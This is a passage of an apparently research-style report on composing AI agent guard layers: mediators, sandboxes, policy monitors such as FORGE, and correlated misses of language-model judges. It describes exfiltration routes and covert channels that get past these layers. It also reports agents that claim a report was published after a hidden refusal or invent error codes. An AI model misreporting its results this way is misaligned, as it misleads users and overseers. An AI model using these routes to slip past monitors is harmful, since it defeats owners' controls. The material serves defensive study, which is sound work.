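The judge failed because SafeAgents limited its output to 256 tokens (word fragments), which was often too few for a model that reasons before it answers. Singh and Srinivasa later replayed all 18 inputs that the judge had received. With the original limit, the same 12 failed because the model used up its tokens before completing a verdict. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the judge reached a verdict on all 18 and never needed more than 420 tokens. Every verdict was to block the call, so the replay doesn't show whether this judge would ever approve a harmless one.

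### A correct block that stops legitimate work

A mediator could also check the payload against a list of acceptable messages. Singh and Srinivasa call such a list a publication contract. Theirs permits a short status message to one address, alone or with an encoded copy of a public file attached. They tested it with SafeAgents and OpenShell on one attack task and its harmless counterpart, with two runs of each:

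| Mediator | Attack runs with a disclosure | Harmless runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Forwards whatever SafeAgents approves | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Exact contract | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Normalized contract | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The exact contract did no better than having no mediator. The harmless messages had the right content, but the instructions in the repository had the line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, and the agent copied those two characters. The contract required a real line break, so the mediator correctly followed its rule when it refused messages the owner wanted delivered.

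The normalized contract converts line breaks to a single format before it compares the message with the list. It still refused both secrets because their content differed from the public file's.

Singh and Srinivasa prove from the procedure's definition that it accepts only the listed content, whatever the agent tries to send. This guarantee is much stronger than the line check's, but it holds only because the permitted messages are fixed in advance, so the procedure couldn't approve an ordinary report whose wording changes every day. They designed the procedure after learning why the exact contract had failed. In a previous attempt, one harmless run reached the step limit before it tried to upload anything.

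Normalization could create a gap if the mediator checks the normalized message but forwards the original, and the receiving server interprets the original differently from the mediator. The mediator can avoid this by forwarding the normalized version.

### How far these results reach

The experiments show that the interaction happens, but not how often it happens in real deployments. They all used one small model, attacks that didn't adapt to the guards, and tasks that Singh and Srinivasa had written and already explored.

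Each task ran twice per configuration, with the model's randomness set to zero, so the 36 attack runs in each row of the 300-run table are closer to 18 separate cases. Two earlier sets of 300 runs on the same tasks had the same harm counts, except that the line check missed one disclosure instead of two. The similar counts make a recording error unlikely, but the earlier runs didn't test any new kinds of task.

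Even with no controls, 24 of the 36 attack runs did no harm, so the sandbox's result of zero harmful runs partly reflects attacks that would have failed anyway. Singh and Srinivasa calculate that even for these tasks, zero harmful runs in 36 is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence.

None of this weakens the explanation of why the mediator reopened the route. One counterexample is enough to show that layers can combine badly, and the equation predicts the same result for any mediator that relies on a destination rule. A stronger model might follow planted text less often, which would lower the counts without changing what the layers let through. However, the researchers wrote the mediator themselves and don't claim that SafeAgents or OpenShell has a vulnerability. An owner whose mediator already inspects content, as Anthropic's does for git, may not have this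 gap.

### Red Hat's test of two sandboxes

Red Hat's July 2026 test of OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine is more encouraging about layering. Three pods ran the same coding agent, two with one of the layers each and the third with both:

| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to an unapproved server | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exploiting a kernel flaw to affect other containers | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

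Red Hat also measured effects directly. It ran the leak as a direct command without involving the model, to test OpenShell rather than the model's caution, and a listening server recorded whether the secrets arrived. For the kernel attack, Red Hat started a new container from the same image on the same machine and checked whether a harmless test file had changed there.

These two layers combine better than Singh and Srinivasa's because they are in series and neither opens a new route.

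Red Hat's test didn't cover the harder cases, though. OpenShell's policy allowed traffic only to the server running the model, and the leak went somewhere else. Red Hat didn't try sending a secret to the approved server. It says OpenShell's rules for web requests check the path, method and headers, so they probably wouldn't distinguish a secret from ordinary text in the body. Red Hat also reported no results for harmless tasks, so the test doesn't show whether the combination blocks useful work.

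Red Hat has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells OpenShift, which includes the virtual-machine layer, and now ships OpenShell as a preview in its AI platform.

Red Hat claims that neither layer interferes with the other, but whether this is true depends on the installation. By default, OpenShell can start without Landlock, which NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists as recommended but not required. Inside a virtual machine, OpenShell has to use that machine's kernel. If that kernel lacks Landlock, moving an agent into the virtual machine could strengthen one layer and weaken the other.

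### Four kinds of interaction

The evidence from agents shows four kinds of interaction, and each has a counterpart among Zave's telephone examples:

| Interaction | Telephone example | How to look for it in an agent's stack |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened route | A forwarded call gets past call blocking | Send a harmless stand-in for a secret along every path, and check what arrives |
| Unneeded block | A "quiet time" feature disconnects a call that the subscriber wanted forwarded | Run required tasks through the complete stack |
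| Hidden refusal | A conference feature absorbs the key tones meant for an automated menu, and the callers don't know what is wrong | Compare the agent's account with the delivered data |
| Unavailable judge | Call forwarding disables voicemail, so nobody can take a message | Count errors separately from verdicts |

Testing each layer alone is unlikely to reveal any of these conflicts. Testing the complete stack only with attacks will also miss unneeded blocks, because a stack that blocks everything passes every such test.

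Hidden refusals are a problem because the agent is often the one that reports to the user. After each of the four refusals under the exact contract, Singh and Srinivasa's agent didn't try again and claimed that it had published the report, although the servers had received nothing. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan's AI research group, describes agents that can't answer honestly without breaking at least one of their rules. These agents invent explanations, such as error codes, and keep doing so once they start. A user who believes an invented server error will look for the fault in the wrong place. To avoid relying on the agent's account, an owner can have the guard report refusals directly to the user.

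Averages can hide refusals as well. In Singh and Srinivasa's 72-run experiment, two of six harmless runs succeeded by the strictest measure in every configuration. Most of the failures were formatting mistakes that occurred with or without guards. But in the harmless upload task, the rule based on history refused ten actions, while the guard alone refused none.

One defence can also disable a judge or filter by cutting it off from its data. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences against false entries in an agent's memory, first separately and then wrapped around one another. In the combined version, the defence that reorders search results could no longer reach the memory store and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the defence crashed, and they fixed the fault before the runs they reported. They point out that a silent failure could have looked like a valid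 result.

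## When do guarantees about single layers add up to a guarantee about the stack?

An owner can't test every combination of layers, so it would help to check each layer once and infer what the whole stack guarantees. Whether that inference is valid depends on the kind of guarantee and on what the layers do to the actions they inspect.

### Safety properties and monitors that halt

A trace is the sequence of actions in one run. A safety property is a set P of acceptable traces such that every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no later actions can extend into a trace in P. "The agent contacts only approved servers" is a safety property, because the first connection to any other server violates it permanently. "The report eventually arrives" is not, because after any finite number of actions the report could still arrive.

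Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program's actions and halt it just before it would violate a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. They also combine in the simplest possible way. If one monitor enforces P₁ and another enforces P₂, the program continues only while both permit its next action, so together they enforce

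P₁ ∩ P₂

in either order. Adding a halting monitor can't break a safety property that already held, because it only removes traces. It can easily block required work, though.

The same reasoning applies when a policy changes during a run. According to Toyoda and colleagues, Progent, a policy engine for agents, only narrows its policy while the agent works. Narrowing a policy can't open a gap in a safety property, but an operator who approves an endpoint in OpenShell during a run can open one.

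Besides complete mediation and protection from tampering, Schneider's result assumes that the monitor can stop the program. Halting a program can't enforce some safety properties, such as "nobody waits more than ten minutes for access", because the clock keeps running.

### Refusing an action and carrying on

Most guard layers for agents refuse an action and let the agent continue. For a single monitor, this makes little difference. Schneider notes that allowing monitors to notify the program instead of halting it wouldn't enlarge the set of policies they can enforce. With two monitors, it can matter a great deal. Suppose the harness permits a push only after a security scan, and the sandbox doesn't let the scanner start:

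1. The agent asks to run the scan. The harness approves and records that the scan has run.
2. The sandbox blocks the scanner.
3. The agent asks to push. The harness finds the scan in its record and approves.

The agent has now pushed unscanned code, even though each layer applied its own rule. If the sandbox had halted the agent at step 2, the push would not have happened.

The fault arises because an earlier action grants a permission. Where a rule works this way, the harness should record the actions that happened rather than the ones it approved. If earlier actions can only take permissions away, as in "send nothing after reading the secret", recording an action that never happened makes the harness too strict but never too lenient.

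### Monitors that change actions

Monitors that rewrite actions can give different results depending on the order they run in. Suppose an agent sends signed messages. One monitor redacts secrets from the text without updating the signature, and another blocks any message whose signature doesn't match its text. If redaction runs first, a correctly signed message that contains a secret is blocked. If the signature check runs first, the same message passes, and is then redacted and sent with a signature that no longer matches.

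| Message the agent sends | Redact, then check | Check, then redact |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, matching signature | Delivered | Delivered |
| Text with a secret, signature matches this text | Refused | Delivered with a signature that no longer matches |
| Text with a secret, signature matches the redacted text | Delivered without the secret | Refused |

Neither order is simply stricter than the other. Checking first breaks the signature rule in the second row, because the text changes after the check. Redacting first keeps both rules but blocks the message in that row, which is a conflict if the owner needs it delivered. A third component that signs the text after redaction would resolve the conflict.

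Delays cause similar trouble. If one layer checks a file and the next holds the upload until the user approves it, the agent may change the file in the meantime. Holding the upload first and checking the file just before it is sent avoids this.

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors*, give a condition that rules out such surprises. Each monitor i has a set Rᵢ of actions that it regulates and a set Xᵢ of actions that it may insert or suppress. Two monitors can run side by side without interfering if

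X₁ ∩ R₂ = ∅ and X₂ ∩ R₁ = ∅

A monitor that only halts has an empty X, so any two such monitors pass the test. The redactor and the signature checker fail because the redactor changes what the agent sends and the checker regulates sending. The harness and sandbox in the scan example also fail, because the sandbox suppresses an action that the harness's rule depends on. If two monitors fail, the programmer has to choose their order explicitly, and the second monitor then works on the output of the first.

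This condition is too strict to use as a pass/fail test for an agent's stack. Any two layers that block the same kind of action fail it, including two harmless copies of one deny rule. It is more useful for finding pairs of layers to examine more closely, especially pairs in which a layer rewrites actions or keeps a record of them.

### How Polymer combines policies

The same three researchers later built a system that lets programmers control these combinations. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2005), in *Composing Security Policies with Polymer*, describe policies for Java programs. When a program is about to perform a sensitive action, Polymer queries the policy, which returns one of six suggestions:

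- Irrelevant: the policy has no rule about this action, so it may run.
- OK: the action may run, and the policy wants to keep track of it.
- Insert: run some other code first, then query the policy again.
- Replace: skip the action and give the program a prepared result.
- Exception: refuse the action but let the program continue.
- Halt: stop the program.

A policy's suggestions are only suggestions because another policy may overrule them. Querying a policy therefore must not change anything, including the policy's own record. Polymer separately notifies a policy just before following its suggestion, and again with the outcome once an approved action has finished. A scan rule written this way would record the scan only after it had run, which removes the fault in the earlier example.

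Combinators merge the suggestions of several policies. The most common one, conjunction, picks the most restrictive suggestion. From least to most restrictive, the order is irrelevant, OK, replace, exception, halt. If two policies suggest replacing the result with different values, the combinator refuses the action because there is no basis for choosing between them. Insertions come before all other suggestions, and the first policy's insertions run before the second's, so the order of the policies still matters there. Another combinator, "Dominates", uses the first policy's suggestion unless it is "irrelevant", in which case it uses the second's.

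Polymer also submits inserted actions to the whole policy. In the signature example, the redactor would insert a second send with the redacted text, and the signature checker would examine that send before it left. The result matches "redact, then check", whichever policy the programmer lists first. However, after the redacted message has gone out, Polymer queries the policies about the original send again, and the checker refuses it because the original text doesn't match the signature (third row of the table). The program gets a refusal even though the redacted message was delivered, and might send it again.

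Checking every inserted action can also create endless loops, if a policy reacts to an action by inserting the same action. Bauer and colleagues break such loops by hiding certain actions from a policy, so somebody has to make sure the exemption is harmless. They tested the system with a policy of about 1,800 lines for an email program of about 50,000 lines, whose source they didn't need to inspect or change. The test is good evidence that explicit combination is practical when all the policies are written in one language and run in one place, which is usually not the case for an agent's layers.

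### Contracts for a proxy and a network namespace

Layers that share no language can still be combined through contracts. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) explains that the assumption is necessary because no component behaves as intended in sufficiently hostile surroundings.

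A common arrangement puts the agent's processes in a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network connections and routes. The namespace's only route leads to a proxy with a list of approved servers.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace | The agent can't change the network settings and starts with no open connections to the outside | Every connection from the agent's processes goes to the proxy |
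| Proxy | All data leaving the sandbox reaches the proxy | The data goes only to approved servers |

The owner wants to conclude that the agent's data goes only to approved servers. The argument is:

1. The agent runs without the privilege to change network settings, and the harness closes all connections before starting it. The namespace's assumption therefore holds.
2. By the namespace's guarantee, every connection from the agent's processes goes to the proxy.
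3. No program outside the namespace sends data for the agent.
4. From 2 and 3, all data leaving the sandbox reaches the proxy, so the proxy's assumption holds.
5. By the proxy's guarantee, the data goes only to approved servers.

Neither contract includes step 3. It is easy to leave out, because "every connection goes to the proxy" sounds the same as "all data reaches the proxy".

Now the owner adds a host mediator that uploads reports from outside the namespace. Step 3 is false, so step 4 no longer follows. Both contracts still hold, because the namespace still sends every connection from the agent's processes to the proxy, and the proxy's contract doesn't cover data that takes another route. The failure that Singh and Srinivasa measured has this logical form. A backup program on the host that copies the agent's workspace to a cloud service would also make step 3 false, and the owner might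 not think of it as part of the stack.

Abadi and Plotkin describe the same problem in general terms in *A Logical View of Composition*. A proof about two processes running together may not cover the case where a third runs alongside them.

The owner can repair the argument in two ways. One is to send the mediator's traffic through the proxy, which makes the proxy's assumption true again, but the guarantee still covers only where data goes. The other is to give the mediator its own contract, for instance that it delivers only messages from a fixed list, and only to the ingestion service. Together, the layers then guarantee that any data leaving the sandbox either goes through the proxy to an approved server or is a listed message to the ingestion service.

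### Replacing a layer

Contract theory, as Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed it, also includes a relation between contracts for deciding when one component can safely replace another. Roughly, the new component must assume no more than the old one and guarantee at least as much.

By this test, a proxy that decrypts traffic isn't a drop-in replacement for one that only checks destinations. It can guarantee more, but it also assumes that every program in the sandbox accepts its certificate. Programs that don't would lose their connections.

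*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) describes how a company can split a specification into two contracts, build one part itself and give the other to a supplier. If each part meets its contract, the combination meets the original specification. Owners of agent stacks also get most of their layers from other organisations, but those layers seldom come with contracts, so the owners have to infer each layer's assumptions from its documentation.

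Lamport (1998), in *Composition*, argues that splitting a proof by component usually adds work, because somebody has to invent the assumptions and then prove them. He allows exceptions when a computer can do much of the work on the smaller parts and when a component will be used in several systems. The second exception clearly applies to guard layers. The developers of a proxy can't know what else will run beside it, so the assumptions about its surroundings have to be stated somewhere. Lamport's objection is stronger for an owner with one small, stable stack, who may do better to model all of it at once.

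### When two layers depend on each other

Layers often protect each other, which makes the argument for the whole stack circular. For example, a sandbox's guarantee that the agent can't edit the proxy's rules may depend on the proxy blocking requests to the service that manages the sandbox. The proxy's guarantee that it blocks those requests may depend on nobody having edited its rules.

Abadi and Lamport show with a small example that such reasoning is only sometimes valid. Two processes each have one variable, which starts at 0. Each process keeps copying the other's variable into its own.

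- Each process guarantees "mine is always 0", assuming that the other's is always 0. Together, both variables do stay at 0.
- Each process also guarantees "mine eventually becomes 1", assuming that the other's eventually becomes 1. Together, neither variable ever changes, so both promises fail.

The difference is that "always 0" is a safety property. For it to fail, some process would have to break it first, and that process's assumption would still be true at that moment. "Eventually 1" fails without any single moment at which a process breaks it.

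To make this exact, Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. Let M₁ and M₂ be the two guarantees, each of which is the other component's assumption. The proof is by induction:

1. Both guarantees hold at the start.
2. If both have held up to step n, both assumptions have held up to step n, so both guarantees hold up to step n + 1.

Without the extra step, both components could fail at the same instant, and each could blame the other.

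For the sandbox and the proxy, the circular argument is therefore sound if both protections are in place before the agent starts and neither layer fails while its assumption still holds. If the agent can act before the proxy has loaded its rules, the first line of the proof is false, and the rest of the proof depends on it.

Circular arguments don't work the same way for required effects, because "the report eventually arrives" is not a safety property. Suppose the harness sends the report once the mediator is ready, and the mediator gets ready once the harness has sent something. Each meets its guarantee if the other does, but neither acts first, so the report is never sent.

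### Why secrecy is harder

"No secret leaves" sounds like a safety property, but in its strongest sense it isn't one. Let out(s, u) be everything an outsider observes when the secret is s and all other inputs are u. For a deterministic system, noninterference requires

out(s, u) = out(s′, u) for all s, s′ and u

so the outsider observes the same thing whatever the secret is. Suppose an agent uploads a public report to one approved server if the first bit of a password is 0, and to another if it is 1. Any single run contains one harmless upload to an approved server. The leak is only visible when somebody compares two runs, and a monitor has only the current one. Schneider concludes that no halting monitor can enforce exactly this kind of policy. It can enforce a stricter safety property that implies it, at the cost of blocking harmless runs.

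Adding a guard can create a leak of this kind. Removing traces never breaks a safety property, but Schneider points out that it can break a restriction on information flow. For example, if a scanner blocks only messages that contain the secret, an outsider who notices that an expected message is missing learns something about the secret. Toyoda and colleagues cite a reported attack that extracts information from a guard's refusals.

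Secrecy can also disappear when somebody connects two components that are secure separately. In this example, ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ:

1. Component A picks a random bit k and sends it privately to component B.
2. B holds a secret bit m. It computes x = m ⊕ k and returns x privately to A.
3. A publishes x ⊕ k.

Considered alone, A is secure in the sense that its public output reveals nothing about its private input x, because k is random and outsiders don't know it. B publishes nothing at all. Connected, they publish

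x ⊕ k = (m ⊕ k) ⊕ k = m

which is the secret itself. The weakness lies in the loop, which lets B choose its message after learning k.

Security researchers found in the 1980s and 1990s that feedback loops are a common cause of such failures. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved Daryl McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds after composition if there is no feedback between the components. McLean (1994) compared several versions of the property. Some of them, including a generalised form of noninterference, still hold when one system only feeds its output into the next, but they can fail when there is feedback. A later version of McLean's work, *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, notes that these properties are outside the scope of Abadi and Lamport's composition principle.

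Tool results, error messages and refusals all feed back into an agent's model, so the favourable results for systems without feedback don't apply to the agent's stack.

Stricter properties do hold when components are combined. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) defines one called restrictiveness, which the combined system has if every component has it. McLean recommends separability, which keeps secret and public activity fully independent. For AI agents, the closest practical equivalent is to keep the secret away from any agent that can publish, for instance by having a mediator hold credentials and never pass them to the agent.

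### What an owner can claim about secrets

The phrase "no secret leaves" can stand for several claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Safety property? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes only to approved servers | Yes | The secret goes to an approved server |
| No request contains the secret in a listed form | Yes | The secret leaves in another form |
| The agent sends nothing after reading the secret | Yes | Harmless uploads fail |
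| Nothing an outsider observes depends on the secret | No | Secure components may lose the property when connected |

The first three can be established layer by layer if the contracts cover every path. The third comes closest to secrecy, because nothing the agent sent before reading the secret can depend on it.

A fixed list of permitted messages offers a useful compromise, because it limits how much can leak. If there are m permitted messages and the agent may send at most one at each of k fixed times, an outsider observes one of (m + 1)ᵏ possible sequences, counting silence as an option. The agent can therefore reveal at most

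k × log₂(m + 1) bits

With 15 possible messages and ten fixed sending times a day, the agent can send at most 40 bits a day, so a random 128-bit key could not leak in full before the fourth day. Replacing the key every three days would therefore prevent a full leak by this route. This limit is itself a safety property, but it depends on the fixed sending times, because an agent that can choose exactly when to send can also convey information through the timing.

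### FORGE and the source of its facts

Some recent guards for agents state their guarantees in this conditional form. The guarantee of KAIROS, the virtual machine whose few channels a monitor controls, depends on three assumptions. FORGE's guarantee is also conditional, and it shows how much a guarantee depends on where a policy's facts come from.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks each action against rules written in Datalog, a logic language for databases. Under one rule, FORGE blocks an action that sends data outside if it depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. To track these dependencies, FORGE maintains a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an edge wherever one may have influenced another. If an agent reads a vendor's document and then a confidential file, FORGE treats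 a later email to an outsider as dependent on both and blocks it.

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never executes, assuming complete mediation and faithful observation. Faithful observation means that the facts the policy uses correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved.

Toyoda and colleagues describe faithful observation as an assume-guarantee contract that constrains the source of the policy's predicates, which are statements such as "this email depends on that file". The rules can't check whether these statements are true, so the code that records events has to guarantee that they are. As with FAVA's graphs, a missing edge can hide a forbidden flow, so FORGE treats each of the model's messages as depending on the entire history the model received. It also waits until the graph is up to date before deciding on an action.

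Both assumptions depend on instrumentation at certain points in the agent's software, such as model and tool calls. If a tool starts a program that later opens its own connection, that connection may bypass all of these points. The owner then needs another layer's contract to cover such connections, for example a network namespace whose only route leads to a component that consults FORGE. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that let the agent modify the policy or the monitor's process.

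In tests on AgentDojo, both the baseline and FORGE repeated the user's request to the model as a further defence. Adding FORGE's rules reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, the agent completed only 33.2% of harmless tasks. FORGE's rule is more permissive because it blocks sensitive data only when untrusted input is also involved.

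That choice weakens the protection of secrets. If the harmful instruction comes from the user, as in Anthropic's exercise with the malicious prompt, the owner may have labelled everything the agent read as trusted. The rule would then let the agent send out the credentials, even though both of FORGE's assumptions hold. FORGE can also enforce a clearance rule that lets an agent send only to recipients cleared at least as highly as itself. That rule would block the disclosure, but it would also block harmless messages from the agent to anyone with a lower clearance.

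## How should a model-based monitor be counted?

The equations and contracts for a stack assume that each layer either allows a given action or doesn't, but a model-based monitor may give different verdicts on the same action. It also misses some harmful actions and blocks some harmless ones.

### Why a monitor has no fixed allow set

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), several language models judged 1,119 proposed agent actions. When three of the models judged about 100 of these actions again, one at a time instead of in batches of ten, between 10% and 16% of the verdicts changed. The model that responds can also differ from the one requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but an older version answered 50 of them, and for 36 of those the only sign of the switch was a field in the log.

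A model with frozen weights, a fixed prompt and no randomness would have an allow set in principle, but nobody could write that set down as constraints for a solver, and any edit to the prompt might change it. The owner therefore has to assume that the monitor allows everything when proving that there are no gaps, and that it might block anything when proving that there are no conflicts. Adding a monitor never helps with either proof, and it can invalidate the proof that there are no conflicts.

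Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes a similar distinction. A program can check a daily cap on payments exactly, so a guard can enforce the cap in every run. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers depends on whether a text contains personal data, which only a fallible judge can decide. For rules like this, Ray proves only a limit on the average risk, and the limit holds only if the harmful actions that occur in deployment resemble those in the test sample.

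### What two miss rates reveal about joint misses

A monitor can still reduce harm, and owners often estimate by how much by multiplying miss rates. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful actions that two layers miss. If either layer can block an action, harm gets through only when both miss it, and

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit holds because the two layers can't both miss more often than the better one misses. The lower limit is above zero only if their miss rates add up to more than 100%, because only then must some misses overlap.

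If two layers have miss rates of 5% and 10%, multiplying them gives a combined miss rate of 0.5%, but this is correct only if the misses are independent. Without that assumption, the combined rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. Adding a third layer with a 20% miss rate leaves the upper limit at 5%.

### How shared difficulty raises joint failure

Layers can miss the same harmful actions even if their builders never communicated. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this happens in systems where several teams each write a version of the same program and the majority's answer is used. They define θ(x) as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. For monitors, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen monitor misses harmful action x, so it measures how hard that action is to recognise.

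If the owner picks two monitors independently, both miss action x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful actions gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. Under independence, the result would be E[θ]² alone, and the variance is zero only if practically every action is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee consider such uniform difficulty unlikely in most applications.

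Suppose 90% of harmful actions are easy and 10% are hard:

| Harmful actions | Share of the total | One monitor misses | Both monitors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

If the two monitors' misses were independent, both would miss the same action 0.059², or 0.35%, of the time. The true rate is about seven times as high. When one monitor misses an action, the other also misses it 43% of the time, because the first miss is a sign that the action is hard to catch.

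This calculation assumes that both monitors find the same actions hard. If their difficulties are θ₁ and θ₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

and the covariance can be negative. If the second monitor is just as accurate but has trouble with a different tenth of the actions, both miss only 0.11%, which is better than independence. An owner therefore gains most from a layer whose weaknesses are different from those of the existing layers.

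### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had tested extensively.

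Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs if the failures were independent. The shared faults occurred across both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers.

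Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of multi-version programming, and some former students objected that the programs were small and that students had written them by a casual process with too little testing. The programs were small, as were those in the critics' own experiments. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their versions failed less often than the critics' did, where failure rates were available. A later NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics favoured, also found that versions did not fail independently. Knight and Leveson claim only that independence failed for the program they studied.

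Redundancy still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.07% for one version to 0.004% for three versions that voted. If the versions had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been about 0.0001%.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading two monitors to more accurate models could therefore make their remaining misses overlap more.

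Models also made similar errors in later measurements. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate logically. To express how much a panel of k judges is worth, Kohli uses the average correlation φ between their errors:

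effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.391, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

None of these studies tested guards for agents, and several concern majority votes. In a stack where one refusal is enough to block an action, the important figure is how often every judge is wrong at once. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On the Colombian law questions, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A stack that blocked whenever any model objected could benefit from this, but it would also raise every model's false alarms.

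Yang's experiment is closer to an agent's stack. It measured joint misses on 560 actions that a guard should have blocked:

| Pair of layers | Missed separately | Independence predicts | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text-matching rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Using models from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with the other models' misses about as much as misses overlapped among models from a single company. The rules probably did better because they work differently from the models, matching patterns in the text of an action without interpreting it.

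Yang found no sign that the rules and the models failed together, but a test meant to establish independence was inconclusive. The rules also had an advantage because their developers had tuned them on two of the three collections of actions. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in those two and 52.9% in the third, which covered areas such as cloud services that the default rules weren't written for. Every layer missed most of the dangerous code collected by another team, and the rules and the models missed many of the same cases.

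A layer's accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0% but caught nothing that any panel of three models had missed. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

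### How many tests are enough?

To measure joint misses, an owner has to run both layers on the same harmful actions, including those that one layer has already blocked. Suppose there are no joint misses in n independent trials. The upper limit p on the true rate, at 95% confidence, then satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no joint misses, the true joint-miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. Confirming the 0.5% from the earlier multiplication would take about 600 trials without a joint miss, and confirming 0.1% would take about 3,000. In one of Yang's collections, each model caught every harmful action that the rules missed, but the collection had only 129 harmful actions, so the true joint-miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

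The trials have to be independent draws from the actions the owner is worried about, so ten rewordings of each of 30 attacks don't count as 300 trials.

Even a large sample bounds only the average miss rate, and an attacker can choose actions that are harder to catch than average. In the example with easy and hard actions, both monitors miss 2.5% of all harmful actions but 25% of the hard ones. If each monitor always gives the same verdict on the same action, an attacker who finds one harmful action that both allow can get it through every time.

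Repeated attempts add to the risk as well. If a monitor misses a share β of harmful actions and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of H attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With β = 5% and 20 attempts, this is 64%.

### False alarms add up

A stack blocks a harmless action if any layer does, so false alarms accumulate as an owner adds layers. If the layers' false alarm rates are a₁, …, aₙ, then

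max(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ P(at least one false alarm) ≤ min(1, a₁ + … + aₙ)

Three of Yang's models wrongly flagged 4, 16 and 18 of 379 harmless actions. Together they must have flagged between 18 and 38 different actions, or roughly 5% to 10%. The more their false alarms overlap, the less the combination interferes with useful work. These counts aren't stable. Two sets of verdicts recorded under the same version of Claude Sonnet had 6 and 76 false alarms on the same 379 actions.

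Low false alarm rates also add up over a long task. At the 0.4% rate of Claude Code's classifier, a task with 200 harmless commands would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were independent.

A block can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent 949 times with and without a strict monitor. The monitor cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor and 5 succeeded only with it. Recordings of an unguarded agent can't show how it responds to blocks, so an owner also has to test the monitor in place.

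### Shared causes

Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. Suppose there is a probability c that a shared fault makes both layers miss, and that their misses are otherwise independent. Then

P(both miss) = c + (1 − c)p₁p₂

With c = 1% and miss rates of 5% and 10%, the joint miss rate is about 1.5%. It can't fall below 1%, no matter how many layers share the fault.

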